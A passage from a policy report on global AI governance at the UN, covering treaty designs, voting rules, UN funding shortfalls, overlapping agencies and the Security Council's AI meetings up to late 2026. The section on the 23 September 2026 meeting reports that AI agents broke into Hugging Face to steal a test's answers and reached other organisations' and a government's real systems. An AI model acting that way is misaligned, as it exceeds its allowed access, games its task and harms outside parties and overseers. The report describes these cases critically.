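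The IAEA's treaty took effect only after at least three of five named states had ratified it, a rule that would be hard to copy for AI. The United States and China are so far ahead in computing power that there is no obvious list of five states from which any three would be enough. Requiring both to ratify would let either block the organisation, but if neither were required, the treaty might take effect without the states whose companies it was meant to oversee.

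#### An organisation outside the UN

States can also found an organisation without the UN, as China proposed to do in 2025 with a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. What such an organisation achieves depends on how many states take part and what they agree to.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, created in 1996, coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its members exchange information and agree on lists of goods to control, but it has no inspectors, and each country decides how to apply the lists. Decisions require consensus, and Russia has used this rule to block updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine. The other members have no formal way to expel it.

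Two states can agree to much more intrusive inspections. Under the START I treaty on nuclear arms, the United States and Russia kept inspectors constantly at some of each other's missile plants. Only two governments had to agree, but either could end the arrangement. Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following year.

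A similar agreement between the United States and China could create stronger powers over frontier AI than all 193 UN members are likely to accept. The other 191 members would have no say in it, though, and it would not help countries that lack computing power or trained staff.

### Starting small and upgrading later

Governments could create the body in one legal form and change it later. The General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization as a subsidiary organ in 1966, governments agreed on a constitution for it in 1979, and it became a specialised agency in 1985. An AI office could likewise begin by coordinating agencies and leave standards or inspections to a later treaty. By then it would have staff who know the subject and a record that governments could judge.

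This route only postpones the problem of consent, because the later treaty would need the same ratifications as one negotiated from scratch. A weak office could make the treaty less likely if governments that oppose a stronger body used the office to argue that the UN already has an AI body.

Turning a subsidiary organ into a specialised agency also makes it easier for states to leave. While the UN Industrial Development Organization was a subsidiary organ, a state could not leave it without leaving the UN itself. It later became a specialised agency with its own membership, and the United States withdrew in 1996. A subsidiary organ may therefore be safer for mapping and planning, which need wide participation more than legal force. Only binding standards and inspections clearly require a treaty.

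### Seats and votes

Large organisations often combine a conference of all members with a smaller board that meets more often. The IAEA has 178 members and a board of 35, and the OPCW has 193 members and a council of 41, so about a fifth of each organisation's members sit on the smaller body at any time.

The IAEA and the OPCW both reserve seats for states with advanced capabilities. On the IAEA's board, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects members to the other 22 for two years. The OPCW divides its seats among regions and sets aside some in each region for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries.

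The OPCW's method of ranking countries within each region would suit AI better. A worldwide ranking by computing power would favour the same few countries, whereas regional rankings would also give seats to the leading AI countries in Africa and Latin America. The rankings would need regular revision because a country's standing in AI can change within a few years.

#### One state, one vote

If each of the 193 UN members had one vote in the body, 97 votes would be a majority, so the 118 countries that took no part in the seven AI initiatives the Advisory Body examined could outvote all the others. This would make up for their absence from earlier talks, but the countries with frontier AI would have little reason to accept binding rules from a body where they could always be outvoted.

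Votes could instead be proportional to financial contributions. If an AI body allocated votes by each country's share of the UN's regular budget, the United States would have 22% and China 20%. Together they could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, but neither could do so alone. Allocating votes by computing power would be much worse, since the United States could pass almost anything by itself.

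The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, approves contested decisions only with the support of 60% of member countries and of countries that provide 60% of contributions. An AI body could adopt a similar double majority for spending and standards. This would protect both the wider membership and the main donors, but would cause more deadlock.

#### Making inaction count

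The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections avoids some of that deadlock. Its council normally needs a two-thirds majority to act, or 28 of 41 members. But a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours, so it proceeds if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it.

An AI treaty could apply the same rule to a request to examine a dangerous model. Since tests are most useful before a company releases a model, a board that took months to agree would often decide too late. States would have to accept the rule before they knew whose model inspectors would ask to see.

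### The standing of companies

Companies hold the leading models, the test results and most of the computing power, so an AI body would need their cooperation even if only governments belonged to it. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a standard-setting body should include non-state members, and suggest it could monitor compliance alone or with industry groups.

Existing organisations offer several models for involving companies and other non-state groups. In the ITU, companies can pay to join the technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker, and all four vote individually. Vaccine manufacturers have seats on Gavi's board.

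A company with a vote might be more willing to share information, and its engineers would probably notice when a proposed test made no sense. But the company would also be voting on its own obligations. The World Internet Conference programme warns of "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies come to control their regulator. It calls for developers to disclose the features of their systems and submit to audits.

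The case for giving companies a vote is stronger in a fund that distributes donated computing time than in a body that sets safety rules. Governments could decide the safety rules, with companies entitled to comment on drafts and required to answer questions. Governments would probably insist on this anyway, since Natorski finds that they have kept the decisive role even in AI forums with many other participants.

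### Assessed and voluntary contributions

UN members owe assessed contributions as a condition of membership. The Assembly approves a budget and divides it among them, and the Secretariat sends invoices due within 30 days, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. For 2026 the United States owes $767 million and China $635 million, while India's share is $35 million, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Voluntary contributions are additional, and the donor usually decides how they are used.

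Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly if it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years. At current rates, two years of US contributions to the regular and peacekeeping budgets come to about $4.3 billion. The United States owed over $4 billion in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). It may therefore be close to the threshold, although larger earlier budgets raise that threshold somewhat. The prospect of losing its vote might not persuade the United States to pay, because it can rarely win a majority in the Assembly.

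The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The Assembly invited companies, financial institutions and foundations, as well as states, to contribute, for example by paying travel costs for participants from developing countries.

This makes the two bodies cheap, but it means that an AI company could help pay for a meeting on how to govern AI. Contributions must be public, so outsiders could at least see that it had. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* argues that new voluntary funds also need rules to stop wealthy sponsors from buying political influence. Limiting any one donor's share would help, as would pooling contributions so that donors could not choose which projects to fund.

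#### Budgets for comparison

| Body | Size |
|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping, July 2026 to June 2027 | $5.1 billion |
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion |
| UN regular budget, 2027 (proposed) | $3.3 billion |
| IAEA regular budget in recent years | Roughly €400 million a year |
| OPCW budget in recent years | Roughly €80 million a year |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | Three full-time staff |
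| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No new assessed money |
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | $1 billion to $3 billion to start |

An AI office with a budget of $10 million would add about 0.3% to the UN's regular budget for 2026, and the US share would be $2.2 million. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA would cost far more, and a $3 billion fund would need almost as much as the whole regular budget for a year.

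### The UN's cash shortage

Even a small office would be hard to start now. In October 2025 Guterres warned of bankruptcy and proposed cutting the 2026 budget by 15% and its posts by 19%, according to a UN meeting summary. The UN reported that month that it had already borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, which covers gaps when members pay late. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

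The cuts did not solve the problem, because members were still not paying what they had approved. On 1 July 2026, the day the Scientific Panel released its first report, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN had no cash beyond August. In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget. By October members still owed that budget $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and India's delegate said a single state owed over 90% of it. Across all the UN's budgets, members owed more than $6.5 billion in September, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

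An old accounting rule made the UN's cash shortages worse. Suppose the Assembly approved $100 million but members paid only $80 million, so the UN spent only that much. The rule treated the missing $20 million as savings and deducted it from members' next bills. If the next budget was also $100 million, the UN would bill members for only $80 million. If they again paid 80% of what they owed, it would receive $64 million.

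At the end of June 2026, governments agreed to suspend this rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN returns only unspent money that it has received. Ramanathan expected the change to leave the UN with over $1.2 billion more cash over the following year, but it does not make governments pay what they owe.

#### What this means for a new body

The Assembly would have to add AI posts to a Secretariat that has just lost 3,116 regular posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Even if the Assembly added them, the money might not arrive, because the UN holds back spending when cash runs short and could easily save by leaving posts in a new office unfilled. Moving staff from existing offices is more realistic, though those offices would have to give up some of their own work.

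A specialised agency or treaty organisation would have its own budget, so the UN's shortage of money would not affect it directly. But it would probably depend on the same large contributors, and a state that disliked the body's decisions could withhold its dues there too.

The World Intellectual Property Organization depends little on government contributions because it earns over 90% of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications. An AI body that certified models could similarly charge developers, so no single government could cut off most of its income. Companies would pay only if they needed the certificate, for example because large markets required it. The body would also depend on the companies it judged, so it would need fixed fees, due whether a model passed or failed.

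## Dividing the work with agencies that already exist

Before governments pay for a new AI body, they will want to know what it would do that existing agencies do not. UN agencies run hundreds of AI projects, and standards organisations, national institutes and a new organisation founded by China work on some of the same tasks. Because these bodies answer to different governments and officials, removing the overlaps between them is harder than finding them.

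### What the activity inventories count

ITU's directory of the UN's AI work covered around 260 projects from 38 bodies, including ITU, in 2020, according to *UN AI actions*. *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists 729 projects from 53 bodies, six of which had not reported before. The average has risen from about seven projects per body to about fourteen. At that average, the six new bodies would account for only 84 of the 323 projects added since the previous edition. Most of the increase came from bodies that were already reporting, which either started more projects or listed more of their existing ones.

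According to UN DESA, the UN's economic and social affairs department, 84% of the projects were linked to specific Sustainable Development Goals, and most of those addressed more than one. Decent work was among the five most common goals. The goals give only a rough idea of the projects' subjects, because they are so broad that most UN work fits at least one.

UN staff enter and update projects in the online Resource Hub, and each entity has a contact person for this, according to the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. By March 2026 the hub held over 800 projects. Self-reporting takes little work, but agencies can leave out failed pilots, and a two-day workshop counts as much as a national programme. The hub also covers only the UN system, so a health ministry could use it to find a training course, but not to check whether a national AI institute had already tested a model the ministry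 wanted to buy.

The inventories themselves have begun to overlap. UNCTAD has a table of agencies' projects under each commitment in the Global Digital Compact. A separate portal on the Compact should help governments spot gaps and duplication before the 2027 review, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI publishes another map, limited to training and other capacity-building. In July 2025 the UN's computing centre opened an "AI Hub" for cooperation between agencies (Surasky, 2025). This hub is easy to confuse with the Resource Hub.

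None of these lists shows which projects should continue. In 2025, ITU reviewed over 100 of its own AI activities by priority, risk, funding, cost and potential to grow, and considered whether to expand, keep or end each one, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). It then grouped its work under three headings and asked its governing council for more money, but did not name any activity that it had decided to end. If one agency finds it hard to close its own projects, a coordinator with no power over agencies would find it even harder to close theirs.

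### Who claims what

| Body | Main claim on AI | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Technical standards, networks, training | Its 194 member states |
| UNESCO | Ethics, education, culture | Its member states |
| UNDP | Projects in individual countries | An executive board under the General Assembly |
| UN human rights office | How human rights law applies to governments and companies that use AI | The High Commissioner, under the Secretary-General |
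| UN disarmament office | Support for talks on military AI | The Secretary-General |
| ODET | Follow-up to the Global Digital Compact | The Secretary-General |
| OECD | Principles, policy data, incident monitoring | Its member governments |
| ISO and IEC, the two main general standards organisations | Standards for managing, testing and describing AI systems | National standards bodies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Joint tests of advanced models | The participating governments |
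| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and capacity-building, mainly for developing countries | Its members, once it opens |

The agencies' claims overlap most often in advising governments. UNESCO, UNDP and ITU have overlapping readiness tools, and ITU also surveyed governments about their AI policies, infrastructure and training needs in 2023 and again from November 2025. ITU plans a guide for turning an assessment into a list of priorities, although UNESCO's assessments already end in recommendations. Both agencies also train officials. In ITU's course, which began in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries, officials draft a five-year plan for governing AI. A small ministry could end up with separate plans from two UN agencies and no guidance on which to follow.

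The OECD is well ahead of the UN in tracking AI incidents. The World Internet Conference programme cites figures, based on the OECD's monitor, that show recorded incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press interest. A UN incident exchange would add most if it collected incidents that never reach the press. The two organisations already share some work without being required to. The OECD commented on the Advisory Body's interim report in 2024, and the Scientific Panel drew on OECD material for its July report.

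The UN handles military AI through separate processes. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on it, with support from the disarmament office. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Natorski cites research on how they have struggled to agree there. A system that both civilians and armies use could come up in either process as well as in the Global Dialogue.

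Each agency's members can also widen its mandate without asking the others. In November 2026, governments at ITU's top conference, which meets every four years, made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority. They had disagreed beforehand over how far ITU should be involved in governing the internet, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. A similar dispute could arise over AI, since ISO and IEC also work on security standards.

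### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization had a founding treaty and 38 founding members by November 2026, but it was not yet fully operating.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. They included China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai. None of the countries named here is in the G7.

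China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to ratify and that preparations for full operations were continuing. The public announcements do not give an opening date or the number of ratifications required. Ratification makes the treaty binding on a government, whereas a signature usually shows only that it intends to join, so the count of 38 members mostly reflects intentions for now.

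According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation's broad aims are international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. China's stated priority is the narrower one of practical projects and capacity-building in developing countries. UNDP, ITU and the UN-affiliated network of training centres also offer these.

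Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative China launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support makes open rivalry with the UN less likely, but it does not settle which organisation does what. Much will depend on money, because a ministry that needs trained staff or a data centre may not mind who pays, and the UN's proposed AI fund has no known pledges. If the new organisation has money and the UN does not, governments may take their requests to the new organisation in Shanghai, and the UN's needs maps would become a less useful guide to who is getting help.

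### How the UN coordinates its agencies now

#### The working group and its white paper

The High-Level Committee on Programmes, where senior officials from across the UN system coordinate policy, set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. ITU and UNESCO lead it and act as its secretariat. The group wrote ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, published a white paper on AI governance in 2024, and produced the Resource Hub.

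The white paper reviewed existing international rules that could apply to AI and institutions that might serve as models. It gave agencies a common account of what the UN already had, which is a sensible start, but it did not name a lead agency for any subject.

In its resolution on the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the General Assembly gave the group the more practical work of mapping capacity-building across the UN and setting up AI fellowships and research programmes. The agencies would still have to supply places and money for the fellowships.

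The group's structure also makes disputes awkward to settle. If the group compared readiness tools and recommended keeping only one, ITU and UNESCO would be judging their own tools, and UNDP, which has a competing one, would have good reason to object to the result.

#### The joint secretariat

In the joint secretariat, ITU and UNESCO coordinate the Global Dialogue, and ODET coordinates support for the Scientific Panel. All three consulted through the working group with the rest of the UN system about the Dialogue and the Panel.

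The arrangement draws on staff who already know the subject. It also gives ITU several roles. ITU co-leads the working group, hosts the Resource Hub and runs the AI for Good summit, and the first Dialogue met alongside that summit. A smaller agency with a complaint about ITU would have few neutral places to take it.

#### A standards exchange without a UN mandate

Governments left the standards exchange proposed by the Advisory Body out of the Compact, but the standards organisations have built part of it themselves. In July 2025, ITU and its partners unveiled an AI Standards Exchange Database, which lists over 800 standards and technical publications from ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The organisations also hold a yearly summit, and at the December 2025 meeting in Seoul they adopted a joint statement on developing AI standards.

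The database saves companies and regulators from searching four catalogues, but it does not do the harder work of comparing standards that the Advisory Body had in mind. ITU alone reports over 470 AI standards and related publications, including those still in development. A small company needs someone with technical authority to tell it which few apply to its product.

#### UN80

Guterres launched the UN80 reform in March 2025 to cut costs, review the tasks that governments have given the UN over the decades, and consider mergers. The Secretary-General can use it to reorganise ODET but not to close a programme at ITU or UNESCO, which limits its use for removing duplicate AI programmes.

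Cuts could therefore fall on the office responsible for coordination and spare the agencies whose programmes overlap. Mergers might not reduce the overlap either. In September 2025 Guterres proposed examining a merger of UNDP and the UN's project services office, but the merged body and UNESCO would still each have their own readiness assessment.

### An example: a safety standard for AI in medicine

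Suppose governments want a common safety standard for AI that helps diagnose patients, such as the X-ray software in the earlier tuberculosis example. The table shows the stages of this work, from principles to use in clinics.

| Step | Who claims it | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on ethical principles | The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO | Two claims |
| Write technical requirements and test methods | ISO and IEC; ITU with the WHO | Two claims |
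| Collect test data from each population | No international body | Gap |
| Approve products | National regulators | One claim per country, but many regulators lack expertise |
| Collect reports of failures | National regulators; the OECD, from news reports | Partial claims, with no complete collection |
| Check general chatbots that give medical advice | Usually nobody | Gap |

The overlap on principles does little harm. In 2021 the WHO published guidance on the ethics of AI in health, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation that also covers health. Both call for human oversight and protection of patients' data, so a hospital that follows one will mostly satisfy the other.

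Overlap in technical requirements could cost more. ISO and IEC have long written standards for medical devices and their software, and ITU runs an AI for Health initiative with the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (ITU, 2026). Suppose one test method required results for every age group and another required results for every type of X-ray machine. A supplier selling in countries that used different methods would have to run both tests. If each test cost $250,000, like the local test in the earlier example, a large manufacturer would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up might stay out of the smaller markets. ITU, ISO and IEC cooperate on standards, so they could prevent this by agreeing on one method early.

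The lack of test data matters more. A standard can require that software work on the patients it will be used for, but someone still has to collect thousands of X-rays from miners in one country and young children in another, have radiologists label them, and keep them from the companies whose products they will test. No international body is responsible for doing this for every country that needs it. Hospitals and suppliers do it where they can afford to, which tends to leave out the populations on which the software is least reliable.

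General chatbots fall outside the system for another reason. Medical device rules normally apply when the maker intends a product for a medical purpose, and a company can state that its chatbot is not for diagnosis even though many people use it for that. The device regulator may then have no power over it, and general AI rules may not require any medical testing. The WHO can publish advice and a national AI institute can test the model, but neither is required to do so or able to keep the product off the market.

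If a new AI body started by writing its own medical standard, it would become the third body to claim responsibility for the second step. It would do more good by paying for the test data and asking one existing body to take responsibility for the chatbots.

### The argument over centralising

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to set out the main trade-offs. A central body would have more political authority than several small ones and would be more efficient, particularly for poor countries, which cannot afford to send diplomats to every meeting.

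But Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warn that a central body could be slow, because large institutions take a long time to agree. The first round of world trade talks, in 1947, took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven. A central body may also be hard to reform, and if it fails, there may be nothing else to take over its work. They conclude that the outcome depends on the design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether separate institutions start to organise themselves.

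In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argue more firmly for strengthening the existing regime complex and improving coordination within it. They expect ambitious new institutions to fail because of rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities.

The World Internet Conference programme, by contrast, proposes a single UN platform because it regards fragmentation as a danger in itself. It argues that AI's risks cross borders and that no country's rules can contain them alone. Yet it also presents the World AI Cooperation Organization as a contribution to global governance, without explaining how the two would share the work. In practice, governments have been adding institutions rather than merging them. Natorski finds that they have put AI on the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums for AI alone. He cites a 2023 review that mapped 47 proposals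 for global AI institutions.

#### The joint secretariat's first year

Events in the first year support Roberts and colleagues on speed. Within eleven months of the Assembly's resolution, the three organisations had helped select the Panel and hold the first Dialogue. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report 120 days later. A treaty organisation would probably still have been waiting for ratifications by then.

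But this was a fairly easy test of cooperation. The Assembly had decided what the two bodies were for and when the Dialogue would meet, and none of the three organisations had to give up a programme, choose between readiness tools, merge training courses or decide who would collect medical test data. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's argument for centralising therefore still holds on the question of authority, as does the World Internet Conference programme's complaint about fragmentation.

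The efficiency argument is only partly convincing. A small country spends less on one Dialogue in Geneva than on seven separate initiatives, but the Dialogue replaced none of them, so in its first year it gave the country's diplomats an extra meeting.

When several agencies work on AI, a country that leaves one can still cooperate through others, which may justify some duplicate training courses. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December. If UNESCO were the only international body working on AI, the country with the most computing power would be about to leave the whole system. Instead, its regulators can still discuss medical AI with foreign counterparts in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, and American companies can help write ISO standards.

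#### Lead agencies

The UN has a middle way in its emergency relief work. Since 2005, relief organisations have divided the work in large emergencies into "clusters" such as health, food and shelter, each with a lead agency, such as the WHO for health. The lead keeps track of who is doing what but does not command the others. It is supposed to fill serious gaps itself when nobody else will, if it has the access and the money.

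An AI version would name one lead agency for readiness assessments, another for medical AI and a third for incident reports. The agencies could agree to this without a treaty, and governments could push for such an agreement in each agency's governing body. A small office such as ODET could propose the leads and publish cases in which agencies refused to cooperate. ODET would suit this role better than ITU or UNESCO because it has no readiness tool of its own to defend.

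Agencies would probably compete to lead on popular subjects such as training and avoid expensive ones such as test data. A lead agency without money could report that nobody was collecting X-rays from miners, but it could not collect them itself. For expensive work like this, a coordinator with a modest budget would achieve more than one with a strong mandate and no funds.

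## What the Security Council has done about AI so far

The Security Council could order governments to act on a dangerous AI system, a power no UN agency has, but so far it has mostly held discussions. Between July 2023 and November 2026 it held four formal meetings on AI and a fifth on technology and conflict, but it does not appear to have adopted a resolution or statement on AI itself. The closest it has come is an October 2024 statement on science, and negotiators removed several practical provisions from it before agreeing on the text.

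### The record since 2023

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president usually holds a high-level meeting on a subject of its choice. Normally only Council members and invited speakers talk in a briefing, while other UN members can also speak in an open debate. Council members can also host informal "Arria-formula" meetings, at which the Council adopts nothing.

- 18 July 2023: The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on AI, a briefing. Delegates called for an ethical framework to govern the technology, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, and Guterres made his call for a new UN entity.
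- December 2023: Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation.
- 21 October 2024: The Council adopted its statement on science, which Switzerland had drafted.
- 19 December 2024: The United States convened a ministerial briefing. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li spoke.
- 4 April 2025: Greece, France and the Republic of Korea hosted an informal meeting on using trustworthy AI to maintain peace, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
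- 24 September 2025: The Republic of Korea held the first open debate on AI, which continued the next day.
- 31 December 2025: Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security.
- 2 September 2026: Members held an informal interactive dialogue, a closed discussion, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.
- 23 September 2026: France convened a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI.
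- 24 November 2026: The Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change.

The Security Council had held three formal meetings on AI by the end of 2025, and none produced an agreed text on AI. As of March 2026, the statement on science was the only text the Council had adopted on technology as a subject in its own right, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council.

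Technology has no agenda item and no regular report, so members mostly discuss it when one of them takes the initiative. The United Kingdom, the United States, the Republic of Korea and France each chose AI as a topic for their month as Council president, with gaps of 17, 9 and 12 months between them. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025. Nearly two thirds were informal, partly because the subject is politically sensitive.

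Before the September 2025 debate, the Republic of Korea asked members which risks were most immediate and how the Council could use its existing tools against them, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also invited states to share good practice in military uses of AI. The Stimson Center, a US research institute, recounts that many developing countries also worried about being left behind.

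### What negotiators cut from the 2024 statement

All 15 members must agree to a presidential statement, so it shows what even the most reluctant will accept. In the statement on science (S/PRST/2024/6), members agreed that new combinations of technologies could bring promise and risks for peace, and that scientific developments must be consistent with international law. They also committed to considering scientific advances more systematically where these affect peace and security.

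Earlier drafts apparently went further, according to Security Council Report, but negotiators removed the additional language. It encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on situations before the Council, referred to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, and mentioned a need to anticipate the effects of science as well as take them into account.

The passage on reporting would probably have made the most practical difference. The Secretary-General already reports regularly on conflicts and UN peace operations. A report on a civil war could have covered, for example, an armed group's use of AI to fake orders from army commanders, without any member calling a special meeting on AI. The passage on expertise could have given ambassadors a steadier source of advice than the scientists invited by each month's Council president. A commitment to anticipate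 would have supported early discussion of systems not yet in wide use. Security Council Report warns that a technology's risks may be harder to contain by the time they are fully visible.

The Council can still do all these things. But a member that wants them cannot point to an agreed text when another member objects.

Similar cuts have happened elsewhere. In 2021 Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity but dropped it after members disagreed about how international law applies to states' online activity and whether the Council would pre-empt talks in the General Assembly. In September 2024, governments negotiating the Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact, deleted a draft section on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI.

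In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece returned to the word "anticipate", urging others to work with them to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". They also promised to keep AI's implications for the Council's mandate under review, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center sees this vagueness as an advantage because it lets interested members monitor AI without first settling who has jurisdiction over it. However, the statement commits only its four signatories, and Slovenia's term on the Council ended the day it was issued.

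Technology came up again when the Council marked 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). That report came before the adoption, and whether the final statement kept the language is unconfirmed. If it did, the language could have more practical effect than the 2024 statement, because the Council has had counter-terrorism machinery since 2001.

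### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he writes that accidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the meeting.

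According to Barrot, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, an average of more than two a minute. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

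France argued that AI belonged before the Council because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is a good argument about misuse, since the Council has long dealt with the spread of dangerous weapons. It is less helpful on loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, which nobody had told the agents to carry out and no state was behind. To cover such cases, France also needed Barrot's claim that models acting outside the limits their designers set are themselves a threat.

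#### What the four speakers asked for

Bengio and Altman spoke in New York, while Amodei and Delangue joined by video. Barrot writes that he "summoned" the executives, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes all four as invited speakers. The table lists the four speakers' requests, mainly as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

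| Speaker | Incidents | Tests and standards | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Co-Chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats |
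| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify states' commitments | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the records of each step an agent took | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Wider use of open-source AI |

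All four wanted better incident reporting, but for different audiences. Delangue wanted the global community to see what agents had done, so that everyone could learn to defend against them. Altman wanted secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Some delay before publication would be sensible, because a full trace may reveal an unrepaired weakness that other attackers could use. But if companies decided how long to wait, outsiders might learn very little.

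A deeper disagreement was about whether companies should be building these systems at all. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Bengio told the Council that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. If he is right, no company can yet meet Altman's condition for the most dangerous systems. Unless a licensing authority decided whether the evidence was good enough, that decision would presumably stay with the company.

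Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that companies that say they would slow down if they could are free to do so. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Delangue objected to frightening stories about AI and said the greater danger was its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, companies and countries.

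None of the executives was neutral. Altman and Amodei proposed standards that their own companies would have to meet. Delangue's company, the victim of the July attack, hosts open models and would gain from their wider use. Bengio has no product to sell. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so his call for licences was presumably a personal view.

#### The members' response

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had taken a warmer view when it chaired the Council's meeting 21 months earlier. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States there for its international leadership on governing AI, in a statement titled *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

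Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. China called for equal attention to development and security. Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and that AI companies were transparent.

The accounts of the meeting by Xinhua, Reuters and the Center on International Cooperation mention no adopted text. Barrot later described the meeting as the first stage of an "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI. That seems too confident, given the American position and the lack of an agreed next step. The heads of the companies involved did answer publicly to governments at the meeting, 72 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

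#### The debate of November 2026

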